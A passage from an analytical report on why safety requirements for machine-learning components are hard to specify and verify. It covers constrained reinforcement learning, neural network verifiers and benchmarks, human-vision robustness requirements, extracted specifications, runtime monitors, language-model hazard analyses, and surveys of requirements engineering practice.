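The team did not train the controller with a limit *d*. It combined reward and penalties in one score, with 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. A collision therefore counts as much as 100 steps in an unsafe zone. Imrie and colleagues do not explain this exchange rate, although it determines which risk the controller takes when it cannot avoid both. The team then checked the requirements by testing:

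| Requirement | Developers' 1,000 trials | Verifiers' 500 trials | 250 trials starting near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 60% of missions succeed | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| At most 20 steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average | 17.5 on average |
| At most 10% of missions end in a collision | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

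Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle generally meets its requirements but fails two of them when it starts near the obstacle. They also conclude that the team should return to its plans for training and testing. But the general success rate of 60.8% comes from 500 trials, which gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so it does not establish that the true rate is at least 60%.

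The limit of 20 steps applies to every mission, but the team compared it with an average. If 60% of missions avoided the unsafe zones and 40% spent 40 steps in them, the average would be 16, but 40% of missions would still break the requirement. The constrained problem has the same weakness because it limits the expected cost. A team could instead set *c* to 1 when a mission passes 20 steps and to 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, *d* would then be the share of missions that may exceed the limit, and someone would have to choose it.

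The controller would also need a count of the steps it has already spent in unsafe zones. Its state contains only 48 range sensor readings, without this count or the remaining energy. Since the network has no memory, it responds to the same readings in the same way after 19 steps in an unsafe zone as after none.

Model checking, the last column of the table, is a formal method that calculates probabilities exactly within a model. Imrie and colleagues' model reduces the world to the stage of the journey, the remaining energy and the distances to the obstacle and the unsafe zones. The team estimated its transition probabilities from 5,000 simulated trials, so errors in the estimates and the simulator carry over into the results of the exact calculation.

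The published formulas also contain mistakes. The codes for reaching the destination and for hitting the obstacle are swapped between the definition and the requirement, so the printed requirement is that the vehicle collide in at least 60% of missions and reach its destination in at most 10%. The penalties also have the wrong sign, so the printed formula rewards collisions. The results suggest that the team used the right versions, but a model checker or training program would have processed the printed ones too.

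If the controller keeps entering dangerous states, Imrie and colleagues suggest adding a shield, which replaces a dangerous action with a predefined safe one. Identifying dangerous actions requires assumptions about what the rest of the world may do. In an aircraft example, *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) assumes that the intruder stays in the same vertical plane and keeps one vertical acceleration, of at most 3 metres per second squared, for the whole encounter. An intruder that starts in level flight can climb at most 150 metres in ten seconds under these assumptions. At 4 metres per second squared it could climb 200 metres, and a shield that relied on the lower limit might allow a collision.

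For a car, the corresponding assumption would limit how suddenly a pedestrian can start to run or change direction. The shield misses real dangers if this limit is too low, but the car may have to stop for everyone on the pavement if it is too high.

### Which complaint leaves which input empty

The interviewed practitioners were mostly describing ordinary development and testing, but their complaints correspond closely to the inputs a proof requires. The last column shows how much of each link comes from the verification literature and how much is inference.

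| Practitioners' complaint | Input it leaves empty | Basis for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions such as "good weather" have no agreed meaning. | *P*, or the states and environment model in reinforcement learning | Cordeiro and colleagues relate *P* to the inputs met in operation. The link to the interviews is inferred. |
| Nobody can say when data are varied or complete enough. | The images around which local robustness defines *P* | Hains and colleagues ask how designers can know that reference data are complete. The link to the interviews is inferred. |
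| Labelling instructions leave open who counts as a pedestrian. | The required label in *Q* | Inferred |
| Accuracy targets take the place of safety properties. | *Q*, or *c* and *d* in reinforcement learning | Imrie and colleagues relate safety requirements to costs. The link to accuracy targets is inferred. |
| Safety goals are hard to break down. | The numbers in *Q* and *d*, and the step from the network to the whole system | Cordeiro and colleagues describe this step. The link to the interviews is inferred. |
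| Nobody clearly owns the specification. | The judgement that *P* and *Q* are the right conditions | Inferred |

The inferred links are plausible because a proof uses the same information as a good test. A team that has not decided whether a wheelchair user counts as a pedestrian cannot write the label into *Q* or mark a test result right or wrong. These links do not show that the complaints keep companies from using formal verification, since many companies may never have tried it or may have found the verifiers too slow for their networks.

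The word "cannot" also fits some rows better than others. A company could decide that its detector must report wheelchair users, name someone to approve *P* and *Q*, or choose a value for *d*. These inputs are missing because nobody has made or recorded a decision. The numbers in *Q* take more work, but Pai and BMW have shown how to derive some of them. For camera images, an engineer can write the parts of *P* that limit brightness or blur, but nobody knows how to write a formula for all realistic images of a pedestrian.

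### What better languages and solvers change

Engineers pass *P* and *Q* to a verifier in a standard format called VNN-LIB. The first version of the format limited each property to one network with one input and one output, and did not define exactly which texts were valid or what they meant. It was also verbose. In an example from Cordeiro and colleagues, a robustness property for a small image takes one line in mathematics and a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB.

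*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, May 2026) presents the foundations of a new version of VNN-LIB, with a formal grammar and a precise meaning for each statement. A property can refer to several networks or to values inside a network, which allows new comparisons. For example, a team that has retrained its detector could check whether the old and new versions always give similar outputs for the inputs in *P*. That would address part of the problem of outdated requirements, but the team would still have to write *P*.

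Many verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round them, so a proof may not hold for the running program. VNN-LIB 2.0 also addresses this mismatch by requiring engineers to declare the type of number. They can permit exact arithmetic only by accepting that the result may be unsound.

Vehicle, one of the higher-level languages Cordeiro and colleagues describe, lets an engineer write a property in terms of the problem, together with the functions *e* and *u*, and translates it into a query for a verifier. An engineer working on ACAS Xu can give distances in feet, and the software scales them. Vehicle would also accept an *e* for a camera, but nobody knows how to define one.

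The solvers are improving quickly. Their annual competition, VNN-COMP, had eight teams and 25 benchmarks in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026 it had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. That year's winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, including all 18 for a network with 138 million parameters. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its makers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

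When researchers introduced ACAS Xu, some of its properties took days to check, and some checks never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances, with a time limit of under two minutes per instance. They proved the property in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47.

Verifiers can also handle a simple object detector. One benchmark uses a reduced version of YOLO on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property requires that at least one box still predict the same object after any small change to the pixels, and α,β-CROWN proved it in 66 of 72 instances. The task resembles verifying a pedestrian detector, but the property is again local robustness and has the same gaps.

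Verification results can be uncertain even when *P* and *Q* are certain. In a benchmark on adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 34 of 50 instances, while two other tools reported counterexamples for 17. The two counts total 51, so at least one instance received both answers. The organisers penalised none of these tools, probably because of a rule that accepts a counterexample if its output misses the required limit by no more than 0.0001. A safety engineer who sets a limit in *Q* should therefore leave a margin larger than the rounding error.

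Another new benchmark, written only in VNN-LIB 2.0, tests whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning that raising a given input never moves the output in the wrong direction. Four tools found counterexamples in all 50 instances. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of the benchmark when they published these results. An aviation engineer would have to say which inputs and outputs should move together, and why, before anyone could tell whether the counterexamples reveal dangerous advice or only violate a property the networks never needed.

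## Can something else stand in for a written specification?

A team that cannot write down what its network should do may be able to get part of the specification from another source. People can recognise pedestrians, datasets record many correct outputs, and some tasks already have an older, trusted program. Researchers have turned each of these sources into properties that a computer can check. Other teams add a runtime monitor instead of specifying the network fully, or use a language model to write the requirements.

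### Human eyesight as the reference

Most people can recognise a car in a photograph covered with frost, so it seems fair to expect the same of a camera system that drives for them. Hu and colleagues turned this expectation into a requirement: if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the component's either. Local robustness usually covers changes too small to see, but this requirement also covers visible ones such as frost, blur and noise.

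The researchers first needed to measure how much a change degrades an image for a viewer. The same added brightness can help in a dark picture and ruin a bright one, so the settings of the editing software would not do. They used an existing measure, visual information fidelity (VIF), which compares a changed image *x*′ with the original *x* and equals 1 when the quality is as good as the original's. They define the visual change as

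Δ(*x*, *x*′) = 1 − VIF(*x*, *x*′),

or 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image.

Let *f* be the component, *f*\* the true labels, *m* a measure such as accuracy, and *t* the largest visual change that leaves people's performance intact. *P* is the distribution of original images, and *P*ₜ is the distribution of images that one kind of change, such as frost, has altered by Δ ≤ *t*. The correctness-preservation requirement is

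*m*(*f*, *f*\*, *P*ₜ) ≥ *m*(*f*, *f*\*, *P*).

For frost, *t* is 0.84, so the component must be at least as accurate on frosted images as on the originals when the frost changes them by no more than that amount. A second requirement, prediction-preservation, compares the component's answers before and after the change, so it can be checked without labels. Its limit for frost is 0.91.

The limits came from an experiment in which about 2,000 people saw images for 200 milliseconds each and chose between "car" and "not a car". For each of eight kinds of change, five people judged each of 1,000 altered images and five judged each original, which gave 80,000 answers in total. Hu and colleagues sorted the images by amount of visual change and set *t* at the point where people's performance dropped significantly.

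They then tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some failures were clear, as when frost raised a standard network's error rate from 0.4% to 4.3% on a set of low-resolution images. Others were slight, as with ResNet50, a widely used network whose error rate rose from 0.43% to 0.93% on larger photographs.

The statistical test is harder to pass than the requirement suggests. A network whose accuracy did not change would pass only about one time in 20, because passing requires strong evidence that accuracy has not fallen by even the smallest amount. With random noise added to the images, for example, the difference in ResNet50's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.61 percentage points. To pass, the network would have had to do 1.645 × 0.61 ≈ 1 point better on the noisy images than on the originals. Since it was right on 99.53% of the originals, it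 would have needed a score of about 100.5%, which is impossible. A usable version of the test would have to allow a small drop in accuracy, and someone would have to derive the size of that drop from the safety goal.

The requirement can also be too easy to meet, because it compares a component's performance on altered images only with its own performance on the originals. In one example from Hu and colleagues, a network recognises one of three original images and two of six altered ones. Both accuracies are 33%, so the network satisfies correctness-preservation. A team would still need a separate limit on how often the detector may miss a pedestrian in a clear image.

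People also have to choose which changes to make to the images. Hu and colleagues started with 50 from existing software, kept the 45 that a hazard checklist linked to possible failures of machine vision, and narrowed these to eight. They assumed every setting of each change was equally likely, although they note that heavy snow may matter less for cars in the tropics. They also left out the checklist's entries about time, because altering a single image cannot show a person starting to run. The requirement therefore does not limit consecutive misses.

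The limits do not carry over to other kinds of images either. Hu and colleagues ran the car experiment on two datasets, with these results for correctness-preservation:

| Change | Limit for larger photographs | Limit for low-resolution images |
|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |

A team building a pedestrian detector would have to repeat the experiment with pedestrians and images from its own camera. Collecting 5,000 answers at 0.2 seconds each would take less than 17 minutes of viewing time. The follow-up study, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024), found that some kinds of change affect people similarly, so researchers could save more time by testing them as a group. It also found a larger gap between people and networks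 than earlier work had detected, especially for blur.

Human eyesight is a sensible minimum for a car, but it is not always enough. People hit pedestrians they fail to see at night, and beyond the limit *t* the requirement does not apply to the component, even if the car is still moving. The team has to decide separately whether the car may drive in such conditions.

### Properties extracted from networks, data and older programs

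Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, looked for a property inside the trained network. In many networks, each neuron is either active, with a positive output, or inactive, with an output of zero. Images of the same kind tend to activate the same neurons. Using a standard set of handwritten digits, the researchers recorded which neurons were active, or inactive, in at least a share δ of the training images of each digit. This activation pattern is the precondition, so every input that produces the pattern for 1 must get the label 1.

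The choice of δ determines how much the pattern covers. With δ = 0.99, 959 of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1 matched its pattern, and no image of another digit did. With δ = 0.9, the pattern included more neurons, and only 126 images matched. Geng and colleagues used a verifier to prove that inputs with a given pattern always get the right label. They report that a proven pattern covered up to 84% of test images, while the small regions around training images that are usually used in local robustness covered none.

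A later paper, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), applies improved patterns to ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision avoidance networks. In one head-on encounter where the right advice is a weak left turn, regions around three reference points covered about 4% of the inputs, while a pattern learned from all of the inputs and then simplified covered 32%. That still leaves about two-thirds of the cases unproven in a network with only five input variables. For VGG-19, a large image network, verifying the patterns was still impractical.

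Jin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AutoSpec*, extract properties from labelled data instead. They train a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data at a threshold on one input until each group has similar labels. Each final group becomes a property: if every input lies within the group's ranges, the output must match the group's label. In one test, the task was to predict the next data rate on a mobile network from the last four. The researchers also tried dividing each input's range into ten equal parts, and compared both methods with hand-written rules, such as that a steadily rising rate will continue to rise:

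| Source of the properties | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 89.6% | 38.9% | 54.2% |
| Equal grid | 77.6% | 99.5% | 87.2% |
| Decision tree (AutoSpec) | 71.9% | 99.97% | 83.6% |

Precision here is the share of covered data points that agree with the properties, and recall falls when no property covers a data point. AutoSpec has a much better F1 score than the hand-written rules because it covers nearly all the data points. But its properties contradict what happened in 28% of the cases they cover, compared with 10% for the rules. A verifier that relied on AutoSpec's properties would often report a correct prediction as a fault. Precision fell to 43% with 4,096 inputs, which is still far fewer than a camera image has.

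Jin and colleagues also give each property a certified accuracy, but this is a weak guarantee because they divide the property's errors by the size of the whole dataset, including data points to which the property does not apply. A property that covers 50 of 50,000 data points and is wrong about 20 of them would count as 99.96% accurate. This helps explain how every AutoSpec property could meet its certified accuracy on the task where precision was 43%.

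When a network replaces an older program, that program can be the reference. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents SpecTRA, a method that records how two trusted algorithms behave. It looks for ranges of inputs in which the algorithms use only some of the possible outputs, and the resulting property allows a network only those outputs. For a network that sets the quality of streamed video, SpecTRA produced 30 properties. One applies when the player has 4 to 5 seconds of video in reserve and the last three pieces each took roughly 3 to 9 seconds to download. The network must then choose one of the two lowest qualities, which makes sense because the video might otherwise stop.

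These properties applied to 96% of one algorithm's recorded decisions in the test data and 59% of the other's, compared with 1% and 7% for earlier hand-written properties. People still had to choose the trusted algorithms, the inputs to consider, and thresholds such as how many outputs a property may allow.

### Do extracted properties record what a system should do?

One objection to all three methods is that they describe what some system or dataset does, while a specification should describe what the component ought to do. It is strongest for activation patterns, because they come from the network under test. As with local robustness, a verifier could prove that a network trained on incomplete labels consistently ignores wheelchair users.

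One test image in Geng and colleagues' first paper matches the proven pattern for 1 but is labelled 7 in the dataset. They present it as a sign that the data are imperfect. They may be right, but the proof only establishes what the network will answer, so a person has to look at the digit to judge whether the label is wrong.

The objection is weaker for AutoSpec's data rates, because the correct prediction is the rate the network later delivered, and the data include it. But for pedestrians, the extracted properties would repeat any gap in the labelling instructions. Jin and colleagues themselves describe a set of properties as a readable summary of the distribution of inputs and outputs.

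There is more reason to think SpecTRA's properties describe what ought to happen, because experts designed the older algorithms behind them and companies have long used those algorithms. But in the test data, one of the two video algorithms broke the properties in 13% of the cases where they applied. For a second task, controlling how fast a computer sends data, the two trusted algorithms broke the properties in about a fifth of such cases, while the neural networks almost never did. Either the trusted algorithms are often wrong or some of the properties are, and the percentages do not show which. Chaudhary and colleagues sensibly call their properties guidance rather than strict requirements. They also want networks to be free to do better than the algorithms they replace.

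Extracted properties are most useful as proposals for an engineer to approve or reject. A streaming engineer can judge a rule about how many seconds of video are buffered, and 30 such rules are few enough to read. A verifier using AutoSpec's properties also found a case in which the data rate had been rising steadily but the network predicted a sharp fall, which an engineer can recognise as suspicious. Nobody can review a list of active neurons, or a range for each of a million pixel values, in this way.

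### A second network as the specification

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid describing a stop sign in pixels by training another network to recognise one. If *f* is the network that drives the car and *g* is the specification network, the property is

for every image *x*: if *g*(*x*) = "yes", then *f*(*x*) = "decelerate".

A verifier can process this because it is a simple condition on the outputs of two networks. A specification network can also help describe realistic images, which earlier preconditions could not do. Xie and colleagues suggest an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its training images. An autoencoder tends to reproduce unfamiliar images badly, so the property can exclude every image the autoencoder reproduces with a large error.

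Xie and colleagues tried the idea on 2,200 small verification tasks involving handwritten digits and traffic signs. The networks had only a few dozen neurons between input and output, and the traffic sign images were shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. One property was that if *g* recognises a particular sign, *f* must classify the image as that sign. The verifier proved this for every traffic sign network, which they attribute to the low resolution. Nearly all the other tasks ended in a counterexample. They had not trained the networks to satisfy the properties, so the experiment mainly shows that existing verifiers can handle such properties on networks this small.

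A proof of this kind shows that *f* agrees with *g*, and *g* can be wrong. If *g* misses 2% of stop signs, the property allows *f* to miss the same 2%. If *g* never reported a stop sign, every car would satisfy the property. If *g* reports signs that aren't there, the verifier can produce a counterexample in which the car was right not to brake. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which describes later work on the method, acknowledges that the guarantee is only as good as the network used in the specification.

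Xie and colleagues recommend training *g* on different data, and preferably with a different design, so that the two networks are less likely to share errors. Different images would not help if both teams of labellers followed the same faulty instruction. The researchers also suggest that regulators or certification bodies could provide reference networks. This would settle who is responsible for *g*, but whoever provided it would then have to specify and test a learned component of their own.

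*The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes software that builds parts of a property into an additional network, so that verifiers with a limited input language can process it. Its developers leave open how much of a property should move into a network. Moving more of the specification into a network leaves less of it that an engineer can read.

### Moving the requirement to a runtime monitor

A runtime monitor flags unreliable output from a pedestrian detector. It does not have to recognise pedestrians itself, and engineers can often build it without ML. But someone still has to specify what counts as unreliable, and the ten practitioners whom Heyn and colleagues interviewed about training data and monitors found this difficult too.

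The researchers sorted the 77 statements about monitors into five groups. They report 13 themes about monitors, but their table marks only 11, which, unlike 13, fits their total of 17 themes for the whole study.

| Group | What makes monitors hard to specify |
|---|---|
| Unexplained decisions | Engineers cannot see inside the model, so they have no account of how it fails. |
| Missing conditions | Metrics, limits and the meaning of the model's confidence are unclear. |
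| Missing guidelines for data | Without a measure of variety, a monitor cannot pick out the new images worth collecting. |
| Overhead | Monitors use memory and computing time, and they reject some correct detections. |
| Unsuitable standards | Companies often base the safety argument on the monitor alone. |

Five interviewees had trouble defining metrics for the monitor's conditions. A rule such as distrusting answers with a confidence below 0.7 is useful only if someone has measured how often the model is wrong at 0.7 and decided whether that error rate is acceptable. Heyn and colleagues therefore recommend relating confidence to measured performance before using confidence in a monitor.

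A monitor also uses some of the car's limited computing power, which other software needs. The test engineer said that "the monitoring needs to be very light in its memory and compute footprint" and suggested that it might even need its own device. If it shares a computer with the detector, it can delay the detector's output, leaving the car less distance to brake.

The test engineer was also concerned that a second check on each detection lowers the share of objects correctly detected. If a detector finds 98% of pedestrians and the monitor wrongly rejects 5% of these detections, the two together find only 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1%. SMIRK's monitor reduced correct detections of the road worker in this way.

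The function developer who objected to relying on the monitor alone said that "the safety is now moved from the model to the monitor instead". Moving it makes sense because a short, conventional program is much easier to specify and verify than a neural network, and the existing standards apply to it. But a monitor that only rejects detections can reduce ghost braking without being able to add a pedestrian the detector missed, so the limit on missed pedestrians still has to apply to the detector.

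A different monitor could slow the car whenever an image looks unfamiliar. This would protect some of the people the detector misses, but only those in images the monitor flags. A team would have to decide how unfamiliar an image must be before the car brakes, and how hard it should brake, given the danger of ghost braking.

Separating the model from the monitor also creates work. If only the monitor counts as safety-critical, engineers have to show that a fault in the model cannot disturb it. The safety manager mentioned protected memory and safe communication between the two as examples of this work.

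Heyn and colleagues recommend dividing the safety requirements between the model and the monitor, which they expect to make monitors faster and less restrictive. This is reasonable, but they point out that safety requirements on the model may lead to requirements on its training data. The team would then have to answer the questions about variety and completeness that the same interviewees could not.

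The evidence for these complaints is narrow. The published results on monitors quote only three of the ten interviewees, and five of the eight quotations are from the test engineer. The study records what these practitioners found difficult, but it doesn't measure how much computing time a monitor takes or how many detections are lost because of it.

### Hazard analyses by language models

Language models can write a plausible requirement in seconds, which makes them attractive to a team that has no requirements engineer. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested them on the hazard analysis that comes before the requirements. They used 3,000 cases from industrial car projects, all involving a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. Certified safety engineers had described the hazard in each case and rated how often the situation arises, how severe the harm would be, and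 how well people could avoid it. A table in ISO 26262 converts these three ratings into an integrity level from A to D, or no level if ordinary quality management is enough.

Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, received three solved examples with each case. Another language model scored their texts against the engineers' versions, and its scores closely matched human experts' scores on a sample of 180.

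| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Naming the people at risk | 0.96 to 1.00 out of 1 |
| Describing how the hazardous event comes about | At most 0.20 out of 1 |
| Choosing the integrity level | Right in at most 42% of cases |
| Recognising that a case needs level A, B or C | Wrongly given no level in 14.9% of such cases |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models describe hazardous events well, which is hard to reconcile with the second row. The last row matters most for safety because if a hazard wrongly receives no level, ISO 26262 calls for none of its special safety measures, and the safety requirement may never be written. Engineers also disagree with one another, but two reviewers of the reference answers agreed about 90% of the time.

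Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made the dangerous mistake more common, raising the share of level A, B and C cases that received no level from 14.9% to 41.0% across the nine models. Yet at least six of the models chose the right level more often overall, and the highest accuracy rose to 53%. This is probably because many cases in the data need no level, so a model that gives this answer more often gains accuracy while missing more hazards. A company that chose its prompt by accuracy could therefore pick the more dangerous one.

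These results cover one malfunction and models from the first part of 2026, so newer models may do better. The high score for naming people at risk suggests that a model could already be useful for checking whether a team's list leaves out someone, such as a wheelchair user. An engineer could easily verify its suggestions.

### Turning requirements into formulas

Other researchers ask a language model to turn a finished requirement into a formula that a verifier can use. They often choose temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports a test of GPT-4o on 112 requirements from two real aerospace systems. The model identified 98.5% of the basic statements that the formulas should contain, but made mistakes in connecting them.

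One requirement used "unless" to mean that a rule holds until some condition occurs, but GPT-4o treated the word as a simple negation. Another required the system to produce a certain output in a valid mode. GPT-4o's formula required the output immediately, while the reference formula requires it "eventually", which allows time to calculate it. Even the reference formula would be inadequate for an emergency brake, because "eventually" sets no deadline and a car that braked an hour later would satisfy it. A person has to supply the deadline, because neither the written requirement nor the formula includes one.

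*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) evaluates six newer models on 15 requirements of varied structure. Each formula comes with a plain-language explanation, also written by the model, so that people who cannot read the logic can check it. This helps only if the explanation matches the formula. If a model mistranslates "unless" in the formula but explains the requirement correctly, the reader will approve the wrong formula. The test set is also small. A model that made no mistakes on 15 randomly chosen requirements could still have an error rate of up to 18%, at 95% confidence.

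In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on whether such formulas describe what a program should do. They used 1,403 small programs from programming contests, 903 of them wrong. They gave three language models, including GPT-5.5, a program and its written requirement, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked them to write a formal specification for a verifier. If the specification matches the requirement, a wrong program should fail verification.

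Some wrong programs passed because the language model wrote a specification that was too weak or that copied the program's mistake. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list but returns the first. A weak specification might require only that the result be a number from the list, while one that copied the mistake would require the first number. The program satisfies either specification, so the verifier reports success. Asking the model to work out the requirement before looking at the program, and then to revise its specification in several rounds, did not fully solve the problem. A competing method that reasons about the program in ordinary language was better at predicting whether the program met its requirement.

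The programs were not safety-critical, but a team can use the same test. Before relying on a property written by a language model, the team can check whether a detector known to be bad satisfies it, such as one trained on data with no children in it. If the bad detector satisfies the property, the property is too weak. The test only shows whether the property catches flaws that someone thought to build into a bad detector.

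## Is the difficulty particular to machine learning, and how strong is the evidence?

People who build ordinary software also complain that requirements are vague, late and disputed. If their complaints match those of ML teams, learning from data may have little to do with the problem.

Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering*, report a survey of 228 organisations in ten countries, which ran in 2014 and 2015. One person answered for each organisation or business unit and chose the five most critical problems from a list of 21. These were the most frequent choices:

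| Problem | Chose it | Called it a major cause of project failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 (48%) | 43 |
| Poor communication with the customer | 93 (41%) | 45 |
| Changing goals or requirements | 76 (33%) | 39 |
| Requirements too abstract to have one meaning | 76 (33%) | 28 |
| Too little time | 72 (32%) | 24 |

ML teams could have made every one of these complaints. Kalinowski worked on both this survey and the later international survey of ML projects, where customers were again a leading source of difficulty. The second most common difficulty in the ML survey, aligning requirements with data, has no counterpart among the 21 problems.

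*Organisation and communication problems in automotive requirements engineering* (Liebel, Tichy and colleagues, 2016) offers a closer comparison because it covers the car industry. It draws on 14 interviews with 15 people at a Swedish carmaker and an Austrian supplier, and the problems it describes do not involve ML. Interviewees described unclear responsibilities in ten of the 14 interviews, a lack of product knowledge among the people who write early requirements in nine, and gaps between high-level and low-level requirements in seven.

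At the carmaker, product planners wrote high-level requirements that were often vague, partly on purpose, to leave engineers room for creativity. Engineers broke these down into component descriptions close to program code. Sometimes they corrected a high-level requirement without telling anyone, so the two levels could contradict each other, and testers still had to check the obsolete version. Secrecy was also a problem, because carmakers withheld details from suppliers to protect their intellectual property.

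These accounts closely resemble the ones from perception teams. The important difference is that somebody at the bottom of the carmaker's chain had written down what the software should do, so a reviewer could compare that description with the high-level requirement and find the contradiction. For a pedestrian detector, the bottom of the chain is a collection of labelled images, and a reviewer cannot tell from them how the detector will treat a person in fog.

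### Safety-critical software without learning

Requirements practice can be weak even at companies that build safety-critical systems. Martins and Gorschek (2020), in *Requirements Engineering for Safety-Critical Systems*, interviewed 19 experienced practitioners at eleven such companies. According to the summary in *Human-Centred Requirements Engineering for Critical Systems* (Madugalla, Dong and colleagues, 2025), practitioners usually gathered requirements through informal interviews and unstructured meetings, and described the documents as mainly a way to demonstrate compliance. No company had requirements engineers who regularly took part in its safety teams.

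Madugalla and colleagues argue for more attention to vulnerable users, so they may emphasise findings that show neglect. Still, if requirements engineers and safety engineers already worked apart at these companies, the arrival of data scientists cannot be the only reason that nobody is clearly responsible for safety requirements. Research was divided in the same way. Madugalla and colleagues cite a review by Martins and Gorschek in which only 11 of 151 studies proposed a way to integrate safety analysis with requirements work.

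In *Industrial challenges with quality requirements in safety critical software systems*, Shahrokni and Feldt (2013) analysed 980 requirements from two projects at a company that develops safety-critical systems. A high percentage concerned qualities such as reliability, robustness and safety, and most of those requirements contained no number. Ambiguous requirements had led to misunderstandings with customers and to high costs late in the projects.

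A requirement such as "the system shall be highly reliable" is too vague to test. ML teams often have the opposite problem, a target such as "93% accuracy" that they can test but have no reason for. Even if the detector meets the target, the result does not show whether the car is safe enough.

Many conventional systems are nevertheless very safe. *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018), a study of the safety profession, cites McDermid and Rae's discussion of how systems became so safe when engineers' techniques were inadequate and poorly applied. This may be partly because engineers can make up for a poor document by reading the program, reusing a design with a long record of safe operation, or adding a mechanical backup. A backup also works for a learned component, as BMW's three sensors show. But reading a neural network's parameters does not reveal which pedestrians it will miss,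 and retraining can change a network that has a good record. The same gap in a document is therefore probably more dangerous when the component is learned.

### What people who prove programs correct say about specifications

Deductive verification means proving mathematically that a program's code conforms to a formal specification. The people who do this work need complete and exact requirements more than most programmers do. Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, interviewed 30 of them for about an hour each and analysed 29 of the interviews, excluding one person who lacked experience with the method. Most of the projects the interviewees discussed concerned algorithms, cryptography, security or systems code.

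Eleven of the 29 said that verification is feasible only with well-defined requirements, or is of limited use without them. Seven found requirements hard to express formally, and five had trouble deciding how much a specification should demand. One said that turning a user's intent into a written form was "the bottleneck". But 12 named the proof as one of the hardest parts, and 16 brought up the speed of their tools, so the specification is only sometimes the main obstacle.

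A sorting program shows what it means for a specification to demand too little. Suppose the program receives a list *x* of *n* numbers and returns a list *y*, and the specification is

*y*₁ ≤ *y*₂ ≤ … ≤ *y*ₙ.

A program that always returns *n* zeros satisfies this condition. The engineer also has to require that *y* contains the same numbers as *x*, each the same number of times, and the two conditions together define sorting completely. The second condition is easy to forget, but it fits on one line, whereas nobody has found an equivalent condition for recognising a pedestrian.

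Eight of the verification experts also said it was a major challenge to connect verified code to unverified code, because a proof often assumes something about how other code will call the program. In an ordinary program, the proof may assume that a list is not empty, which another line of code can check while the program runs. The detector's proof assumes that the camera image is realistic, and no such check exists for that.

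Twelve interviewees found it hard to maintain proofs as software changes, which resembles the requirements debt that Saeeda and Abraham describe in perception systems. In the verification projects, the software would report when a code change broke the proof, but when a team retrains a detector, nothing automatically reports that the written requirements are out of date.

These interviews support the objection that the difficulty is general, and they may understate that difficulty. If verification experts avoid projects with unclear requirements, most of their experience comes from programs that are relatively easy to specify. A company that needs a pedestrian detector cannot choose an easier task. The sample also leans towards research, since 21 of the 30 interviewees worked in the academic or public sector and 17 helped develop the tools they used. However, 27 of the interviews covered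 projects at companies or with industrial partners.

### The task and the training are separate causes

The comparison so far mixes two differences between a sorting program and a pedestrian detector. Engineers can define sorting in terms of the program's inputs, and programmers write the sorting program by hand. The two do not always go together:

| | Engineers can define the task in terms of the inputs | They cannot |
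|---|---|---|
| Programmers write the rules | Sorting program | Hand-written pedestrian detector |
| The component learns from data | ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to avoid each other | Neural pedestrian detector |

A programmer who tried to write a pedestrian detector by hand would also have no definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Aviation engineers, however, were able to write exact properties for the ACAS Xu networks because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. The missing definition therefore comes from the task of recognising things in images. Machine learning made the problem urgent because it let companies build useful components for tasks that nobody could specify.

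Learning from data adds difficulties of its own. Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues (2024), in *How mature is requirements engineering for AI-based systems?*, describe the difference as one between deduction and induction. Conventional developers state requirements and translate them into code, while an AI system acquires its behaviour from examples. This changes several familiar problems:

| Problem | In ordinary software | With a learned component |
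|---|---|---|
| A vague requirement | A programmer chooses a meaning, and the code records the choice. | The meaning depends on the examples and labels, and no line of code records it. |
| A new version | Programmers can list the lines they changed. | Retraining can change the answer to any input. |
| A wrong output | Engineers can usually trace it to a fault and correct it. | Some errors are normal, so the requirement must say how many and which kinds are tolerable. |
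| A promise to the customer | Developers can often agree on the behaviour before they write the program. | Nobody knows the achievable accuracy before training. |
| Unclear responsibility | Departments and suppliers leave decisions to each other. | Data collectors and labellers also make decisions about behaviour. |

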